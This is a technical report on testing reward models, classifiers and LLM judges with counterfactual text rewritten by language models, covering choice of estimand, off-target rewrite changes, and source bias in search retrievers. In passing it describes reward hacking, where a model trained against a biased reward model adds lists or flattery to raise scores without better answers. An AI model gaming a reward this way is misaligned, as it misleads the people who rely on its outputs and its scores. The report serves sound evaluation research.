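# Testing Reward Models and Classifiers on Text Rewritten by a Language Model: Distribution Shift and How to Correct It

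## What is measured when a model is tested on rewritten text

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use that score as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write what human raters prefer. A classifier takes a text and returns a label or a probability, such as the probability that a film review is positive. A language-model judge is a general language model instructed to grade. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines one as a function from a question and a candidate answer, inserted into a prompt template, to a single score. For testing purposes, all three are functions from text to score, and this report calls them *scorers*.

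A scorer gives the response y to the prompt x the score R(x, y). The level of the score usually means little. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)). The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Adding ten points to every score changes no preference, so what a reward model favours depends on the differences between its scores.

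Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person picked the better one, because nobody writes down in full what the model should reward. These choices reflect people's habits as well as their judgements. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to treat lists as good answers. If developers then train a language model against it, the language model produces more lists and scores higher without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. If developers use the same reward model to rank language models, the ranking partly reflects how much formatting each one uses.

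Dependencies of this kind persist in recent models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and four of the five strongly favoured markdown. On a subsample of only 30 pairs, those four picked markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators picked it 57% of the time on average.

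A model that depends on an attribute is not necessarily flawed. A sentiment classifier, for example, should respond to sentiment. The method in *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether it should be.

### The naive comparison

The obvious test needs no rewriting at all. Collect some texts, mark each one as having the attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0), score them all, and subtract the mean score of the texts without the attribute from the mean score of the texts with it. This is the naive comparison. With enough texts it settles on

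E[R(X, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y) | W = 0],

where E stands for an average over the collection and the part after the bar says which texts go into it.

Suppose a scorer ignores sentiment and gives 5 points to a film review without typos and 3 points to one with typos. Suppose also that people who hated a film tend to type in a hurry, so 60% of negative reviews contain typos but only 20% of positive ones do. The negative reviews then average 3.8 points and the positive reviews 4.6. In the naive comparison, positive sentiment appears to add 0.8 points, although it has no effect on the score.

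This is confounding, which means that something other than the attribute varies with it in the collection and also affects the score. More data does not help, because a million reviews would only pin down the 0.8 more precisely. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about reward models in general, using the example of a scorer that rewards only length. Helpful answers tend to be longer, so the naive comparison would make this scorer appear to measure helpfulness, but a developer who trained a language model against it would get longer answers.

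In the example, comparing misspelt negative reviews only with misspelt positive ones reduces the difference to zero, because there is only one confounder and the evaluator knows what it is. But real reviews also differ in length, vocabulary, genre, formatting, and in many other ways that nobody has labelled.

### The effect of changing one attribute

What the evaluator wanted to know is what would happen to the score if the sentiment of a review changed and everything else about it stayed as it was. The language of potential outcomes, which statisticians developed for experiments, makes this exact. For each prompt X, imagine two responses. Y(1) has the attribute and Y(0) lacks it, and they are otherwise identical, down to the topic, the writing level and the typos. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between their scores:

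ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

In the invented collection above, the average difference is correctly zero. A hurried review has typos in both its versions and a careful one has them in neither, so no review's two versions differ.

Only one text in each pair exists. Someone who hated a film wrote an angry review, but never wrote the review they would have written, in the same hurry and with the same slips, about a film they loved. In a drug trial the same problem has no direct remedy, since a patient who took the drug cannot also have not taken it. *Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) studies the effect of texts on human readers and has a similar problem, because each reader reads one text and gives one response. Testing a scorer is easier because the evaluator can score any text with little effort, as often as they like, so only the other text is missing, and someone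 can write it.

A rewriter is a language model that the evaluator prompts to rewrite a text with the attribute switched. Reber and colleagues used prompts that asked for the response to be, for example, longer or more positive, and told the model to "change *nothing* else". The original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, two texts meant to differ only in the attribute. The evaluator scores both texts with the model being tested and averages the difference over many pairs to get the single-rewrite estimate of the average treatment effect.

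Rewriting is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

### Who writes the missing text

People rewrote text for such tests before language models did. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to revise 2,500 film reviews, reversing the sentiment while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. One of the classifiers they tested, a small recurrent network trained on original reviews, labelled 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, not much better than chance. It had relied on features that correlate with sentiment, such as the film's genre, which the workers had left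 unchanged. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a similar resource from human-edited restaurant reviews.

Researchers then built models specifically to generate counterfactuals. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, on 186,451 pairs of related sentences. A user gave the model a sentence, a code for the type of change (such as negation, deletion or a one-word swap) and, optionally, blanks to mark where the change should go. People still had to label the output, but this took around 70% less effort than writing counterfactuals from scratch. The edits were mostly local. The model could change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids", but it had no option for making a whole review more formal.

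Prompting a general language model removed that limit. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared a large language model's counterfactuals with Polyjuice's, and the approach spread from 2023. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues prompted a model to change one concept in a text while holding fixed the confounding concepts named in the prompt. They measured the concept's effect as the difference between a classifier's outputs on the new and original texts, and found that this explained the classifier's behavior well.

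Prompting has since become routine. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit pairs of responses and see whether judges change their verdicts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has GPT-4o add a suspected bias, such as needlessly polished language, to the response that lost a comparison, and then retrains the reward model on the result. Some systems prompt repeatedly, with feedback after each attempt. *iFlip* (2026) does this and reports that validity, meaning success in changing the label, rose by 78.8% on average over its baselines, while similarity to the original text fell by about 5%. That is a good trade-off for many purposes, but the harder one pushes a text to change in one respect, the more the rest of it tends to change too.

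### Two gaps

In the first gap, the pair differs in more than the attribute. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten a film review, the short version had also lost its HTML line-break tags, which nobody had asked for. Such off-target changes can move the score. If y(w) is the perfect counterfactual, with the attribute set to w and all else intact, and Re(x, y, w) is the text that the rewriter actually returns, the resulting error in the score is

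ε = R(x, Re(x, y, w)) − R(x, y(w)).

The evaluator cannot compute ε directly, because doing so requires y(w), the text that was missing in the first place. Definitions of bias have the same problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* defines an unbiased judge as one that gives the same expected score before and after any transformation that preserves an answer's facts and logic. A difference in scores then counts as a particular bias, such as one towards formal tone, only if the transformation changed nothing except the formality of the tone.

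A more careful rewriter narrows the gap but does not close it. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit of a text is a compound treatment, because an attribute can only be expressed in particular words, which have their own frequencies and grammar. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model under test changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence in each question, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference is well within chance, although the 14.9% figure reported alone would look like a serious sensitivity to gender.

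The second gap concerns which texts the measured effect applies to. Language models change the texts they edit in recognisable ways. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) uses this to build a detector, since rewriting a human text shifts it towards the language model's own distribution, while rewriting a machine-written text leaves it roughly where it was. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of the same essay drafts by people and by language models. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, and the shift remained worrying even when the models were told to edit minimally or correct only the grammar. The texts that come out of the rewriter (the rewrite distribution) are therefore a different population from the unedited texts that the evaluator set out to learn about (the original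 distribution).

An effect measured in one population may not hold in another. Lin and colleagues found that the effects of linguistic attributes on readers of hateful comments changed significantly from one body of social-media text to another. Human editing raises the same doubt. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) considers whether it matters that the film reviews revised by crowd workers come from a different distribution than the originals, and concludes that testing on real data from other domains, where they exist, is generally more informative.

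The gaps are easy to confuse, but a one-line film review can show how they differ. The review below and its scores are invented, and all the edits were made by hand. The imaginary scorer gives 2 to any misspelt text, 4 to a correctly spelt negative one, and 5 to a correctly spelt positive one.

| Text | Sentiment | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| teh acting was awful from begining to end (the original) | negative | typos | 2 |
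| teh acting was superb from begining to end (the perfect counterfactual) | positive | typos | 2 |
| The acting was superb from beginning to end. (a typical rewrite) | positive | correct | 5 |
| The acting was awful from beginning to end. (the rewrite, turned negative again) | negative | correct | 4 |

The first gap is between the actual effect of switching the review's sentiment and the effect an evaluator reports. For the review as its writer typed it, the switch has no effect, because the score is 2 either way. An evaluator who compares the original with the typical rewrite, which scores 5, reports an effect of 3 points, all of it due to the repaired spelling.

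Rewriting twice deals with this problem by comparing two correctly spelt versions, which differ in only one word. Their scores differ by 1 point, which is the true effect of sentiment on this scorer for correctly spelt text. The second gap is that this is not the effect for the review somebody actually wrote. The two effects differ because correcting the spelling does not add the same number of points to the positive and negative versions: it adds 2 to one and 3 to the other. An effect of 1 point may be the right number to report if the scorer will only be used on tidy, machine-written answers, but not if it will be used on what people type into a box.

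## Choosing the effect and the population before rewriting

Suppose an evaluator has a thousand chatbot answers, some with numbered lists and some without, and wants to know how lists affect the score. They could remove the lists from the answers that have them, or add lists to the answers that don't, and measure how the scores change. The two estimates of the effect can differ, even in sign, so the evaluator has to decide which one matters before generating any rewrites.

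### Texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it

The effect on texts that already have the attribute is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The name comes from drug trials, where the treated are the patients who took the drug. The effect on texts that lack the attribute is the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). In symbols,

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

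ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0].

Both subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, but they start from different texts. For the ATT the original is Y(1) and the rewriter removes the attribute. For the ATU the original is Y(0) and the rewriter adds it. The ATE over the whole collection weights the two by how common the attribute is. If p is the share of texts that have it,

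ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

Here is an invented scorer that likes lists in instructions and dislikes them in conversation.

| Kind of answer | Effect of a list on the score | Share of the answers with lists | Share of the answers without lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +3 | 90% | 20% |
| Conversation | −1 | 10% | 80% |

The ATT is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points, and the ATU is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points. For the same scorer, the ATE depends on how many answers in the collection have lists. It is 2.04 if eight in ten have them, 1.2 if half do, and 0.08 if only a tenth do. In the last case, an evaluator would probably report that lists make no difference.

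Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that one real reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Reber and colleagues see no general reason for the ATT and ATU to be equal, and note that human preferences are often asymmetric too.

Which effect to report depends on how the evaluator will use it. A developer about to train a language model that rarely writes lists should care about the ATU, because training will reward the model for adding lists wherever they raise the score. A developer who plans to strip the formatting from answers before scoring them needs the ATT. The ATE makes sense when the mix of texts is meaningful, which it often isn't. For one experiment, Reber and colleagues sampled film reviews so that exactly half were positive and half were long. Those proportions are sensible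 for a test but don't describe film reviews in general. Reporting the ATT and ATU separately at least lets readers see how much the ATE depends on the mix.

Rewriting can also be harder in one direction than the other. The ATT of helpfulness requires making helpful responses less helpful, and Reber and colleagues found that safety-tuned language models did not readily do this.

### The attribute alone, or with its usual company

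Optimistic writing usually contains positive emotion as well, so an evaluator measuring the effect of optimism has to decide whether to let positive emotion change with it or hold it constant.

In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues define the *natural effect* of an attribute as the difference in average score between texts that have it and texts that lack it, with everything else distributed as it normally is in each group. The natural effect of optimism therefore includes part of the effect of positive emotion, which is more common in optimistic texts. The *isolated effect* includes only the effect of optimism. Suppose a scorer adds 1 point for optimism and 2 for positive emotion, and that 90% of optimistic texts express positive emotion, compared with 30% of other texts. The isolated effect is then 1 point, and the natural effect is 1 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 2.2 points.

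For a scorer, the naive comparison estimates the natural effect, so it is the right tool for predicting how much higher optimistic posts will score than other posts when a platform scores posts as they arrive. The natural effect is specific to a body of text, and Lin and colleagues estimate it for another by giving more weight to the texts that resemble the new ones.

They preferred the natural effect because optimism so rarely appears without positive emotion that its effect alone is hard to interpret. The same researchers took up the isolated effect in a later paper, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024). They consider machine-written texts that contain factual errors and also tend to be inflammatory. If such texts have a bad influence on readers, nobody can tell from the natural effect of the errors whether to fix the errors, the inflammatory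 language or both. Someone debugging a reward model is usually in this position and so wants the isolated effect.

An isolated effect still depends on the choice of population. If V is everything in the text apart from the attribute, the isolated effect is the average of R(1, V) − R(0, V), with V drawn from the same distribution in both terms. Lin and colleagues offer two practical choices for that distribution. Drawing V from the whole collection gives an isolated version of the ATE, and drawing it only from the texts that have the attribute gives an isolated version of the ATT.

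They also assume *overlap*, meaning that the attribute has some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text is like. Optimism without positive emotion nearly violates this assumption, because hardly anybody writes that way. A rewriter will still produce such a text on request, and the scorer will give it a score, but the resulting effect may be true of the scorer and yet matter little for the texts it will actually be used on.

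### What the policy itself would write

One way to keep to texts that actually occur is to use no rewriter at all. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues define a reward model's bias in terms of a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is the model that produces the responses. If π(x) is the range of responses that the policy would give to the prompt x, the bias towards an attribute is the average over prompts of

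E[R(x, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(x, Y) | W = 0], with Y drawn from π(x).

The evaluator estimates it by sampling many responses to one prompt, sorting them by whether they have the attribute, subtracting one group's mean score from the other's, and repeating this for every prompt. This is a naive comparison made within each prompt, so differences between prompts no longer distort the result. For example, a scorer will not appear to reward lists just because it gives higher scores to answers to how-to questions. Other differences between responses to the same prompt can still distort the result, which will include the effect of length if the policy's answers with lists are also longer.

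Wang and colleagues call this definition natural but did not use it, because the average over all possible responses is hard to estimate accurately and responses with the attribute can be very rare. They sampled responses from six open language models and checked them for 17 suspected biases. Eleven appeared in at most 6% of responses, and five in practically none. An opening that promised objective analysis without political bias appeared in 0.4%. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 5,000 responses for each prompt to collect 20 examples.

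So they used counterfactual pairs. Their definition calls for two rewrites, one that adds the attribute and one that removes it. Because most sampled responses already lacked the attribute, they saved money by using the original as the version without it. They therefore measured something close to an ATU. This shortcut works less well for the more common attributes. The most common, a remark praising the user's vigilance, appeared in 33.1% of the sampled responses, so about a third of its pairs would have compared two texts that both had it, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

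The pairs can also test features that the policy's own responses lack. Triple spaces between words appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses, yet the rewriters inserted them with 99.2% success, and the reward model often scored the text with them higher. Wang and colleagues concede that a language model trained against this reward model might never learn to use triple spaces, since it would have to produce them by chance before it could be rewarded for them. They still think such biases are worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge in training. That seems right for auditing the reward model, but the policy's own responses, where there are enough of them, are better evidence for predicting what the next round of training will do.

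### The instruction defines the attribute

An instruction to make a response "more helpful" doesn't define helpfulness, so the result depends on how the rewriter interprets the word. Reber and colleagues contrast this with a longer instruction that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. The longer instruction is more precise, but it describes a different attribute and will nearly always lengthen the text. An evaluator who switches between the two has changed W, even if the results are still labeled "helpfulness".

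The instruction should also list what must stay the same. By default, Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to preserve the response's style, tone and approximate length. For tests of formatting, they added factual content and all other formatting to the list. When the attribute was invented detail about a fictitious event, they told the rewriter to preserve whether the answer refused or complied. Otherwise, a rewriter could have added the details by turning a refusal into a compliant answer, and the measured effect would have included the effect of complying rather than refusing on the score.

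A list like this can contradict the attribute. One suspected bias was the use of long, multi-sentence bullets instead of short, punchy lines, but the default list required the rewriter to keep the length and style the same. Only 77.3% of those rewrites had the attribute, the lowest rate of the 17, possibly because of this contradiction.

The rewriter may also need to see the prompt. Reber and colleagues showed their rewriter only the response, which they call a limitation for attributes such as helpfulness, because a recipe that would help someone who asked about cooking is useless to someone who asked about history.

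### One attribute, many texts

Even a precise rewriting instruction can be followed with different wordings. An evaluator can change a patient's gender in a medical question by swapping the pronouns or by stating the new gender outright, and a model may react differently to the two. Yang and colleagues connect this to what epidemiologists call *treatment variation irrelevance*, the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same outcome. This assumption often fails in medicine. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within weeks and others continue for months, with or without supplements, so there is no reason to expect a single effect on a baby's weight. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when the assumption fails, a person has no unique potential outcome under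 the treatment.

In practice, Y(1) in the ATE formula is whichever of many possible texts the rewriter happened to produce, although the formula makes it look like one text. For example, one film review joked that the cast's acting instructors should break in and apologise for the performances. GPT-4o made the review positive by sincerely praising the instructors' work, which removed the joke. A fond joke would have been just as positive but might have scored differently.

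Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the literature on causal inference:

- make the treatment so specific that the remaining versions no longer matter;
- vary the wording and show that the effect stays stable;
- accept an average over versions, and establish when that average means something.

Their method is a form of the last, and they note that it measures an average over the particular wordings used, not the effect of gender itself. Wang and colleagues came closer to varying the wording by using rewriters from three companies and looking for biases that held up across them. This is good evidence that the biases don't come from the quirks of any one rewriter, but weaker evidence that they don't come from tendencies all three share.

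### Texts that cannot have the attribute

Some texts have no value of W for the rewriter to switch. Reber and colleagues found this with sentiment in HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations. In one response, the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size or perfectly square. The question is neutral, but W has only two values, and this response was labeled negative. After the rewriter made the response positive and then negative again, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

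In other responses in the collection, the rewriter reversed something other than sentiment. One response listed what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a graduate. When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the reward model's score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the reward model strongly prefers positive sentiment, even though the rewrite had reversed a factual claim.

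GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them. One response asked the user what they meant by "task rabbit". The rewrite, which was supposed to be more positive, explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to help with tasks, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. That pair compares a request for clarification with an answer. To prevent this, Reber and colleagues added an explicit instruction to rewrite questions without answering them.

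Some texts, such as neutral questions, can't be rewritten to have a sentiment. Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by reading the rewrites, and used only datasets where the attribute was consistently well defined. An evaluator can also exclude individual texts, but should do so by a rule about the originals that is fixed in advance. Dropping rewrites because they look strange would make the remaining population depend on which texts the rewriter could handle. Whether the evaluator excludes datasets or individual texts, the result applies only to texts that can have the attribute, and the evaluator should say so when reporting it.

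### What to write down first

An evaluator who has seen the scores can usually find some combination of wording and population that produces a striking effect. Wang and colleagues guarded against this in their follow-up on invented details by writing the attribute's description before looking at the test set results. Reber and colleagues found that instructions need trial and error, but the evaluator can do that on a separate batch of texts, reading the rewrites without scoring them, and then leave the wording unchanged.

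The table shows an example record for the question about lists. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the estimate is supposed to approximate.

| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scorer | The reward model's exact name and version, with the template that joins prompt and response |
| Prompts | 500 how-to questions from real users; no general conversation |
| Source of texts | One answer per prompt from the language model that is about to enter training |
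| Attribute | At least one numbered list; leave out answers of a single sentence |
| Instruction | The full wording, what must stay the same, the name of each rewriter, and whether it sees the prompt |
| Estimand | The isolated effect on answers without lists (ATU), averaged over the versions that the named rewriters produce |

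## How rewritten text differs from the original, and how scorers react

How much a rewriter's off-target changes distort the measured effect depends on whether they are the same for every text and whether the scorer responds to them.

### What changes unasked

Changes to spelling and formatting are the easiest to see, and some rewriting prompts include instructions to make them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes a prompt for rewording résumés while keeping the qualifications fixed and the length within 10% of the original, but the prompt also specifies "clean, beautiful formatting". If a model then scores the reworded résumé higher, the formatting may be the reason.

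A language model's version of a text can be longer or shorter than the original. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the abstracts that language models wrote for scientific papers were two to three times as long as the originals until the prompt set a length limit. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Cocktail, a collection of search passages with machine-written counterparts, the machine-written version is often shorter.

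The register also changes. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) found that words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more frequent in GPT-4-Turbo's text than in the human-written text it started from.

A reader is less likely to notice that the text has become more predictable. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*. A language model goes through the text and gives each word wᵢ a probability, based on the words before it. For a text of n words,

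PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Machine rewrites usually have lower perplexity than their originals, even when the meaning is the same. Perplexity is lower when a language model gives the words in a text higher probabilities; if it gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, give two reasons for the difference: a language model tends to pick likely words, and it has already lost some rarer phrasings in training.

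### Changes to every text, and changes that depend on the edit

Suppose the rewriter tidies every text it rewrites, and the tidying adds c points to the score. Let τ be the true effect of the attribute. When the rewriter adds the attribute, the tidied text is the one that has it, so the evaluator measures τ + c. When the rewriter removes the attribute, the tidied text is the one without it, so the evaluator measures τ − c.

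If the attribute truly adds 0.3 points to the score and tidying adds 0.5, the attribute seems to add 0.8 points when the rewrite inserts it and to subtract 0.2 when the rewrite removes it. An evaluator who tried only one direction would not see this discrepancy. The two errors cancel in the average only if exactly half the texts have the attribute, which gives the correct ATE of 0.3. If a fifth of them have it, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, twice the true effect.

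Other unrequested changes depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. A rewriter might add enthusiasm when it makes a review positive, but add nothing comparable when it makes one negative. Suppose the attribute's true effect is 0.3 points, and the unrequested changes raise the score by 0.5 when the attribute is added and by 0.1 when it is removed. The two estimates are then 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so averaging over a balanced collection no longer removes the bias.

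*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested whether language models favour job applicants who trust AI, using 566 real résumés whose self-introductions a language model rewrote to express different attitudes. The sceptical introductions could easily have come out angrier than the trusting ones, which would have mixed the effect of anger into the results. To prevent this, the researchers required the same professional tone throughout and had the sceptics talk about verification, accountability and human oversight. This controls for tone, but it also limits the experiment to diplomatic sceptics, and employers will meet some who are much blunter.

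### How easily a classifier can tell the texts apart

Zhao and colleagues measured the total change without separating it into parts. To test whether a model had been trained on a particular author's work, they needed comparison texts from the same distribution that the model had never seen. They made these by giving GPT-4-Turbo ten of the author's texts as examples and asking it to paraphrase another in keeping with them. The prompts they print use patent descriptions of inventions such as fuel injectors and fuel cells. These descriptions are already formal and well spelt, so corrected typos would not reveal which texts were paraphrased.

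They then trained classifiers to distinguish originals from paraphrases and tested them on held-out texts. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier rates a random paraphrase as more likely to be a paraphrase than a random original. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, reached 76.2%. A two-layer version of GPT-2 trained from scratch, which can also use word order, grammar and style, reached 99.0%.

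Matching the vocabulary of human-written text does not remove every difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained a generator to favour human-written text over its own output, the bag-of-words classifier's accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing, while the GPT-2 classifier still reached 58.9%. Comparing word counts is therefore not enough to show that rewrites resemble the originals.

The evaluator also cannot tell from the AUC how wrong the estimate will be. Zhao and colleagues also split one blogger's posts at random, without rewriting any. The GPT-2 classifier could barely separate the two halves, with an AUC between 52.0% and 58.6%. Yet the existing test for training data wrongly identified unseen posts as training data every time, because it is sensitive to small differences in perplexity and similar measures, which differed slightly between the halves.

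A large difference in the text can also have little effect on some scorers. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) presented the qualifications of 102 invented job candidates in five ways: bullet points, padded text, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the jumbled text that results when software extracts it from a document. A rule-based check rejected any version that altered the facts. Each scorer graded the résumés one at a time. A new presentation changed the outcome of a comparison between two candidates in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases for scorers based on language models, but in only 4.0% and 5.2% for two older methods that match keywords.

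The test was easy for the keyword scorers because the benchmark deliberately keeps many key phrases intact. Some comparisons were also between equally qualified candidates, where a very small shift in scores counts as a change. For one model, jumbled layout changed more outcomes than AI polish did (47.2% against 40.4%), so the instability is not specific to machine-like prose. Even so, the contrast between scorers shows that a rewrite shifts the estimate only if the scorer responds to what the rewriter changed.

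### Search models and predictable text

Some of the most detailed evidence on how scorers respond comes from search. A *retriever* is a scorer that takes a query instead of a prompt and rates how relevant a document is to it. Researchers had noticed that retrievers built on pretrained language models often rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this *source bias*. Wang, Dai and colleagues tried to explain it.

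In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote documents with little more than the instruction "Please rewrite the following text", at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The rewrites therefore had nearly the same meaning but different perplexities. Human annotators checked their quality. A retriever called ANCE gave higher scores to rewrites with lower perplexity, and the correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets.

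Small differences in meaning might still have affected the scores, so they also used an *instrumental variable*, a standard device in economics. The instrument has to affect perplexity and have no other route to the score. They chose the source of the document, meaning whether a person or a machine wrote it. The method first predicts perplexity from the source, and then predicts the score from that predicted perplexity. With an instrument that takes only two values, the standard version of this estimate comes down to a ratio:

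β₂ = (mean score of rewrites − mean score of originals) / (mean perplexity of rewrites − mean perplexity of originals).

Across six retrievers and three datasets, the estimate was significantly negative in 10 of the 18 combinations, meaning that lower perplexity led to higher scores. It was positive in two, but not significantly.

The weakness is that the ratio's numerator reflects every reason rewrites score higher than originals, and the method attributes them all to perplexity. If the rewriter also changes the length or vocabulary, and the retriever responds to either, β₂ is wrong. Assuming that only perplexity affects the scores is a lot to assume, because a rewriter changes many things at once. The temperature experiment doesn't need the assumption in the same form, although temperature can also change more about a text than its perplexity.

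Wang, Dai and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why perplexity should matter. The retrievers they studied start out as language models trained to fill in missing words, and developers then train them further to match documents with queries. Let L₁ be the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for filling in words, L₂ the loss for matching a document to a relevant query, and d the document's internal representation. Under certain conditions,

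∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d,

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small change that makes every word of the text easier to predict then also raises its relevance score, and the argument assumes that a machine's rewrite does this. If a rewrite makes some words easier to predict and others harder, the score could move either way, because the entries of K differ in size. The conditions are strict. The representations of a document and a relevant query must point in the same direction, the final layer's weights must have a special form, and the later training must leave the original word-filling machinery working. The proof also replaces one of the model's standard operations with a simpler, linear one.

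If perplexity is the cause, subtracting its effect should remove the bias. They estimated this effect, β₂, from 128 examples in one dataset, DL19, and subtracted β₂ times the perplexity from each document's score. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, the correction overshot, and all six retrievers switched from favouring machine-written documents to favouring human-written ones, four of them strongly. On TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, all six still favoured machine-written documents. The correction can reverse the bias, but one coefficient does not fit every collection.

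### The relevance labels as a cause

Huang and colleagues propose instead that the retriever learns the preference from its training labels. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and scored the five top-ranked passages from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written), giving higher ranks more weight. Five of the retrievers had learned from *relevance supervision*, meaning passages labelled as relevant to particular queries. All 70 of their results leaned towards machine-written text, though not all significantly. The other retrievers gave mixed results. One of these, SimCSE, had no such labels and leaned towards human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

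They then trained SimCSE on MS MARCO, a large collection of labelled search results. After training, it favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets and was neutral on the other. Since the underlying model was the same before and after, this is strong evidence that the training caused the change.

The labels have this effect, in their account, because relevant passages in MS MARCO differ from the rest in style as well as content. The relevant passages have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance will therefore score machine-written text higher.

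To test this, Huang and colleagues trained retrievers on the same relevant passages but varied the irrelevant ones. One version used irrelevant passages that annotators had marked as relevant to another query, so the relevant and irrelevant passages had similar styles. The average preference was −0.023 in this version and −0.109 when the irrelevant passages came from the wider collection. The retrievers trained on the first version were also worse at finding relevant passages, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the irrelevant passages can change how hard the training task is. They describe the labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, but not its only cause.

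Both explanations involve perplexity, but they conflict over where the preference comes from. Wang, Dai and colleagues call source bias an inherent problem of retrievers built on pretrained language models, but SimCSE is built on one and had the opposite preference until it was trained on the labels. Their mathematical argument also covers only a document and a query it is relevant to, so it can't explain why changing the irrelevant passages made the preference almost five times as strong.

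The two studies got opposite results for the retriever Contriever. Wang, Dai and colleagues found that it favoured machine-written text on DL19 and SCIDOCS, while Huang and colleagues found that it favoured human text on both. The studies used different measures and may also have used different versions of the model. After Huang and colleagues trained Contriever on MS MARCO, it favoured machine-written text on both datasets.

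The weak correlations between perplexity and score that Huang and colleagues found are probably compatible with the strong one in the temperature experiment. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, their correlations were only −0.033 to −0.021, compared with −0.8 in the temperature experiment. But most of those pairs involve documents about different things, and a document's content should affect its score far more than its predictability does. The temperature experiment held content nearly constant, as an evaluator with counterfactual pairs also tries to do, so even a weak dependence on perplexity can show up clearly there.

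The labels seem to be the stronger explanation, because the retraining experiment changed little besides the training. Neither study tested a reward model, but developers train those on labelled comparisons too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators liked lists, and a reward model could learn that preference as a shortcut. If so, how strongly a reward model responds to rewriting will depend on its preference data, and results for one reward model will be a poor guide to another.

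### Judges and machine-written text

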